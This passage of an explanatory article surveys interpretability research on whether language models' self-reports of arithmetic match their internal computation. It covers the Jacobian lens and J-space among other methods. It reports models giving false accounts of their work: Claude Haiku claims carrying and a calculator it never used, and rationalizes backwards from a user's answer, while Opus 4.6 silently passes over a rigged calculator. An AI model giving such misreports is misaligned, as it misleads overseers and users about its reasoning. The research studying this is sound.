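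About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of that model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a recognizable pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. But the researchers had to define the patterns themselves, and they counted a neuron as a match if the overlap exceeded 60%, so some neurons may fit their assigned patterns only loosely.

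If Haiku works this way, its report is wrong to describe steps in order, as well as wrong about the carry. The heuristics would all contribute in no particular order, and adding 6 and 9 would be one influence among many. Ameisen and colleagues regard their findings as broadly in agreement with this account, but they add that the heuristics build on one another. For example, the 6-and-9 feature activates a feature for totals ending in 5.

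*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* also argues that models learn shortcuts that map a few input digits to one output digit. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, such a shortcut would need information from all four digits, because 3 and 5 give 8 or 9 depending on the ones digits. It could produce the 9 without a separate step for carrying.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models switch methods when the wording changes. They compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, and found a core set of neurons that the models use in all three formats. For problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This makes it less likely that Haiku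 uses the school method in some settings and parallel pathways in others, although none of the formats was a conversation like the one in which Haiku described its method.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They found that three public models place each number on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. A number's position on a circle repeats after a fixed period, and the periods they identified were 2, 5, 10 and 100. For a circle of period T, the number a is at the angle

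angle = 360° × a / T

A model can add two numbers by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle of period 10, the number 36 is at the same angle as 6 (216°), and 59 is at the same angle as 9 (324°). These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and 180° corresponds to 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, which corresponds to 95.

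To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran one of them, GPT-J, on one sum and inserted its representation of a number from a different sum. They measured how strongly this pushed the model toward the different sum's answer. Inserting only the part that fitted the helix had about 86% of the effect of inserting the full representation. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they suggest that the clock method may be one of several that models use together.

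On this account, Haiku's report would be wrong about what the model was adding. The small circle does something like "6 + 9", but it discards the full turn, which is where the carry would come from. The large circle never separates the tens from the ones. Ameisen and colleagues think this account is largely compatible with theirs, because circles of different periods can supply both precise and approximate information. But they note that some of Haiku's important features, such as one for totals that begin with 9, do not fit the circles.

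### Separate circuits for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) give the account most favorable to Haiku's report. They found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. In one example, they had Llama 3 8B add 347 and 231, but replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity during 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed from 578 to 573. On the additions they tested, the swap changed the answer exactly as intended 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

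These experiments avoided sums with a carry, but a further one used a carry to test the kind of change that could not be tested with Haiku's 98 and 1998. The researchers again started with 347 + 231, but this time replaced its units activity with that from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The answer should be 582 if the units neurons also pass on the carry, and 572 if they supply only the last digit. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582.

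If Haiku works like this, "I added the ones" and "added the tens" would both be roughly true, although the model would do both at the same time. The carry would remain unexplained. Llama gets sums with carries right, so something must adjust the tens digit, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism does this. Haiku's "carried the 1" could then refer to that mechanism, which nobody has yet found.

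They also suggest that heuristics and digit circuits may be the same thing seen at different scales. For example, they found a neuron among the hundreds neurons that responds to totals from 900 to 999. It can be described as a heuristic for size or as a detector for a 9 in the hundreds place.

### Models that do represent a carry

Some models do have an internal quantity that resembles a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, a public model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as it added three ten-digit numbers. This model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to allow for a carry before it has written the digits that produce it. At each position, Wen and colleagues could read out both the total of the current column and a graded quantity they call the carry potential:

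carry potential = (total of the next column to the right) / 10 + (total of the one after) / 100 + …

The correct carry is the carry potential rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column totals 14 and the units column 11, so the carry potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The model seems to estimate the carry potential with some noise. When the true value is close to a whole number, such as 0.99, a small error can change the carry and make the digit wrong by one. Wen and colleagues found that errors were concentrated near whole numbers.

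For the tens digit of 36 + 59, the carry potential would be 15 / 10 = 1.5, which gives a carry of 1. The explanations "carried the 1" and "3+5+1=9" would have some justification for a model that worked this way, although it would have estimated the carry without first working out the ones. The case for applying this to Haiku is weak because Haiku produced 95 as a single token, so it did not have to produce a tens digit before working on the ones.

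Small models trained only on arithmetic are clearer examples. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model to add six-digit numbers accurately, worked out its method, and reused its circuits in a model that also subtracts. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small multiplication model explicitly represents the incoming carry at the blank space before each digit of the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies models that write out column addition, changing the incoming carry while keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed.

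So the lack of a carry in Haiku's graph is not a general limit of language models. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* argues that the difference comes from training, because large general-purpose models learned from data that never required systematic carrying. Haiku's training text probably contained many descriptions of carrying, but to predict "95" after "36+59=", the model only had to get the number right, by any method.

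## When language models' reports match their arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 first and then wrote that it had carried the one. A model can also write out its steps before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning and amounts to a concurrent report. The comparison with a person thinking aloud is imperfect, because a person's words mostly accompany the work. A model uses the text it has already written as input for each new token, so its written steps become part of the calculation. Later steps may therefore depend on earlier ones, even if the model misdescribes how it reached one of them.

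### A square root and a cosine

In March 2025 Anthropic described accurate and inaccurate written steps, again from Haiku. One problem required the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph contained features for the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't readily compute without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

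The researchers concluded that Haiku had guessed, though they couldn't rule out a calculation missing from the graph. The guess might have been an educated one, since cosines tend to lie near 1 or −1. A third of all angles have a cosine above 0.87 or below −0.87.

In a third example, the user claimed to have solved the cosine problem by hand and gotten 4. Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from the user's answer to find the cosine that would produce it.

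| Step | What Haiku wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | 0.8 | The square root of 64 is 8 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | A value from a calculator | Apparently a guess |
| Cosine of 23,423, after the user suggested 4 | 0.8 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. Haiku accurately reported using 0.8 in the next step, where 5 × 0.8 gives 4, but it falsely claimed that 0.8 was the cosine it had found.

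The researchers then changed the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's steps led to the new answer each time. On the square root problem, it still found that the square root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing. Anyone can make this check without seeing inside the model, much as psychologists check a child's report against response times.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the same kind of backwards reasoning in several families of models, using multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored one option. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes (simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity) could predict whether it would rationalize the hinted answer. Thinking aloud is supposed to capture a person's thoughts before they can forget or reconstruct them. But if a model already leans toward an answer when it starts writing, even a report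 it gives while working can be a reconstruction from the start.

### Reading words the model hasn't said

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a way to read some of what a model calculates without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how strongly the activity in a given layer disposes the model to say it, either immediately or later in the text. Apart from some rescaling,

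score of a word = sum of (each number in the activity × its average effect on that word)

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, 2 and 1. If their average effects on "nine" are 0.5 and 0.3, "nine" scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. If their average effects on "ten" are 0.1 and 0.4, "ten" scores 0.6, so the lens ranks "nine" higher. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 pieces of text, which separates the activity's general tendency to make the model say "nine" from its effect in one particular sentence.

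The paper calls the patterns the lens finds the J-space. About 25 are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available for speech, reasoning and other processes, while most processing continues unconsciously.

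In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". The researchers applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly". In successive layers it showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the rest of "crookedly", which the model was about to write. In a larger set of trials, such answers almost never appeared when the model wasn't told to calculate, so they didn't come from the copied text.

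Nobody asked the model how it had reached seven. The experiment shows that the intermediate value was in a form the model could have put into words, which is weaker evidence than an accurate report of its strategy would be.

### Changing a pattern to change the answer

To test whether reports depend on these patterns, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

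Researchers also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the representation's variation. Swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes the findings by saying that Claude will tell you what is in its J-space if you ask what it's thinking about. This slightly overstates the result, because a word can be among the five most likely answers without being the one the model gives. Naming a sport is also much simpler than describing a method.

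An arithmetic example is closer to a description of a method. The researchers gave models the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, to answer without written steps. In Claude Opus 4.5, the lens showed 21 first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers. They then replaced individual patterns in Sonnet 4.5:

| Pattern replaced | Answer this should produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21, with 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the likeliest answer |
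| 42, with 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the likeliest answer |
| "doubled", with "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the likeliest answer |
| 7, with another number | 42 plus the new number | The new answer became more likely, but 49 stayed ahead |
| 4 or 17, with another number | An answer based on a different first sum | Almost no effect |

Inserting 63 in one place produced 133, which is 63 doubled plus 7, while inserting it in the other produced 70, which is 63 plus 7. The model evidently carried out the remaining steps on the inserted number. A report that it had added 4 and 17, doubled the result and added 7 would therefore describe the order of the computation well.

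### Removing the patterns

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active patterns at each token, across a range of layers, while sparing those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy fell to near zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate fact, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

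On school mathematics problems, the removal hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results means the model doesn't have to hold them internally.

This is a form of reactivity, but its effect is the opposite of the one in Russo and colleagues' long additions, because writing appears to reduce the load on a model's memory instead of adding to it. Written steps may therefore be a good record of a solution that used them, but they are poor evidence of how the same model answers when it has to reply immediately.

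### Results without the steps inside them

These findings suggest that a model may be able to report the results it passes from one step to the next, such as 21 and 42, but not the pathways that produce a result within a step. It could then accurately describe how it solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and still give a false account of how it added 4 and 17. Haiku's sum of 36 and 59 would count as a single step, so its false report of carrying would fit this hypothesis.

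This is an inference from several results. Gurnee and colleagues did not test it directly by asking the model how it had added two numbers and comparing its answer with the computation. Their closest evidence is in the last row of the table, where changing the patterns for 4 and 17 had almost no effect and 21 appeared already computed. They concluded that the first addition took place outside the J-space.

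Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step computations. They cite Ericsson and Simon for this claim. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit and point to Haiku's addition report, but say that the evidence is still insufficient.

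A result from Gurnee and colleagues complicates the hypothesis. They applied the lens to a feature that responds to sums ending in 95 and found that the connections that activate it favored numbers ending in 5 and numbers near 95. These resemble the outputs of Haiku's two pathways, so the lens can partly read some information from inside a single addition. But no single word means "a number ending in 5", and the lens showed this property only as a faint preference for many separate numbers. The model may represent this information without having a convenient way to put it into words.

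Asking a model for information can also make that information reportable. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. The lens showed no such count while Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a text. When the task was to state the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Asking about addition might similarly bring out an estimate such as "near 92". However, the character count is a result, and reporting it doesn't require access to the process that produced it.

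### Doubts about extending the findings to sums

The evidence for arithmetic is less secure than the evidence for words. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping a pattern would change the answers to several questions. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way the lens doesn't capture. The second possibility would weaken the inference about 4 and 17, because a swap that misses the model's real representation of 17 would have no effect no matter where the addition took place.

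Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to repeat the work on a public model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Several findings replicated, but the arithmetic one did not. Nanda thinks an error in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failure. Another possible reason is that many models split numbers into separate digits, which would leave the lens with no single token for 21.

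Even so, Nanda finds the original arithmetic results persuasive. The intermediate values appeared in the right order, and a second method, which didn't use the lens, found that each value mattered at about the depth where the lens had shown it. But he cautions that the lens shows which quantities a model is using and little about how it computes them. This limit partly explains why no method is visible inside a single addition. Tracing the same sum with a method that follows pathways, such as an attribution graph, and comparing the result with the model's own description would provide better evidence for the hypothesis.

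Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, question whether the J-space is a single system. They accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but these might become available through separate mechanisms, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. If so, a model's ability to correctly name the sport it chose is little evidence about whether it can accurately describe how it does arithmetic. They add that the lens selects patterns for their effect on the model's output, so the patterns' influence is partly to be expected.

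### Whether the computation causes the report

A model that always reported using column addition would sometimes be right by luck. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore requires a report to be grounded, meaning that the report would differ if the internal state it describes were different.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic's released models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes were probably not lucky guesses. Other details in the successful reports, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may still have been invented.

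The same test could work for arithmetic, but only if the model can't infer the change from its own answer. If researchers replaced 21 with 63 and the model answered 133, it could subtract 7, halve the result and correctly report 63 without any access to the change itself. Two of the swaps in the table avoid this problem because both produce 70. In one, the model still doubles 21 but ends up with 63 instead of 42. In the other, it triples 21. A model that reported doubling after the first swap and tripling after the second could not have inferred the difference from its answer.

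### Scoring reports and training better ones

Scoring many reports would require a faster check than tracing each computation by hand. Gurnee and colleagues tested an AI agent that used the lens to judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had been doing in six transcripts. Two of the transcripts contained puzzling arithmetic. In one, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the other, the model repeatedly calculated 24 as the answer to a geometry problem but finally gave 48.

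On these two transcripts, the agent did about as well as an agent using a more resource-intensive tool that describes a model's activity in sentences. But the claims came from earlier work with that tool, so the comparison partly measures whether the two tools agree. Judging a model's report of how it did a sum would also require a way to examine what happens within a single step.

Researchers might instead train models to describe their computations correctly. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that this could also change the computations. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give answers based on ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but they did not train its behavior in the tasks themselves. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, still fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software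 bug. Removing the ethics-related patterns that the training had strengthened raised the score to 0.22.

If arithmetic works the same way, a model trained to explain sums in terms of rounding might start to add by rounding. Its reports would then become accurate because the training had changed its arithmetic, so they wouldn't be evidence of how it added before. The effect might be weaker for a single addition, which seems to happen largely outside the J-space.
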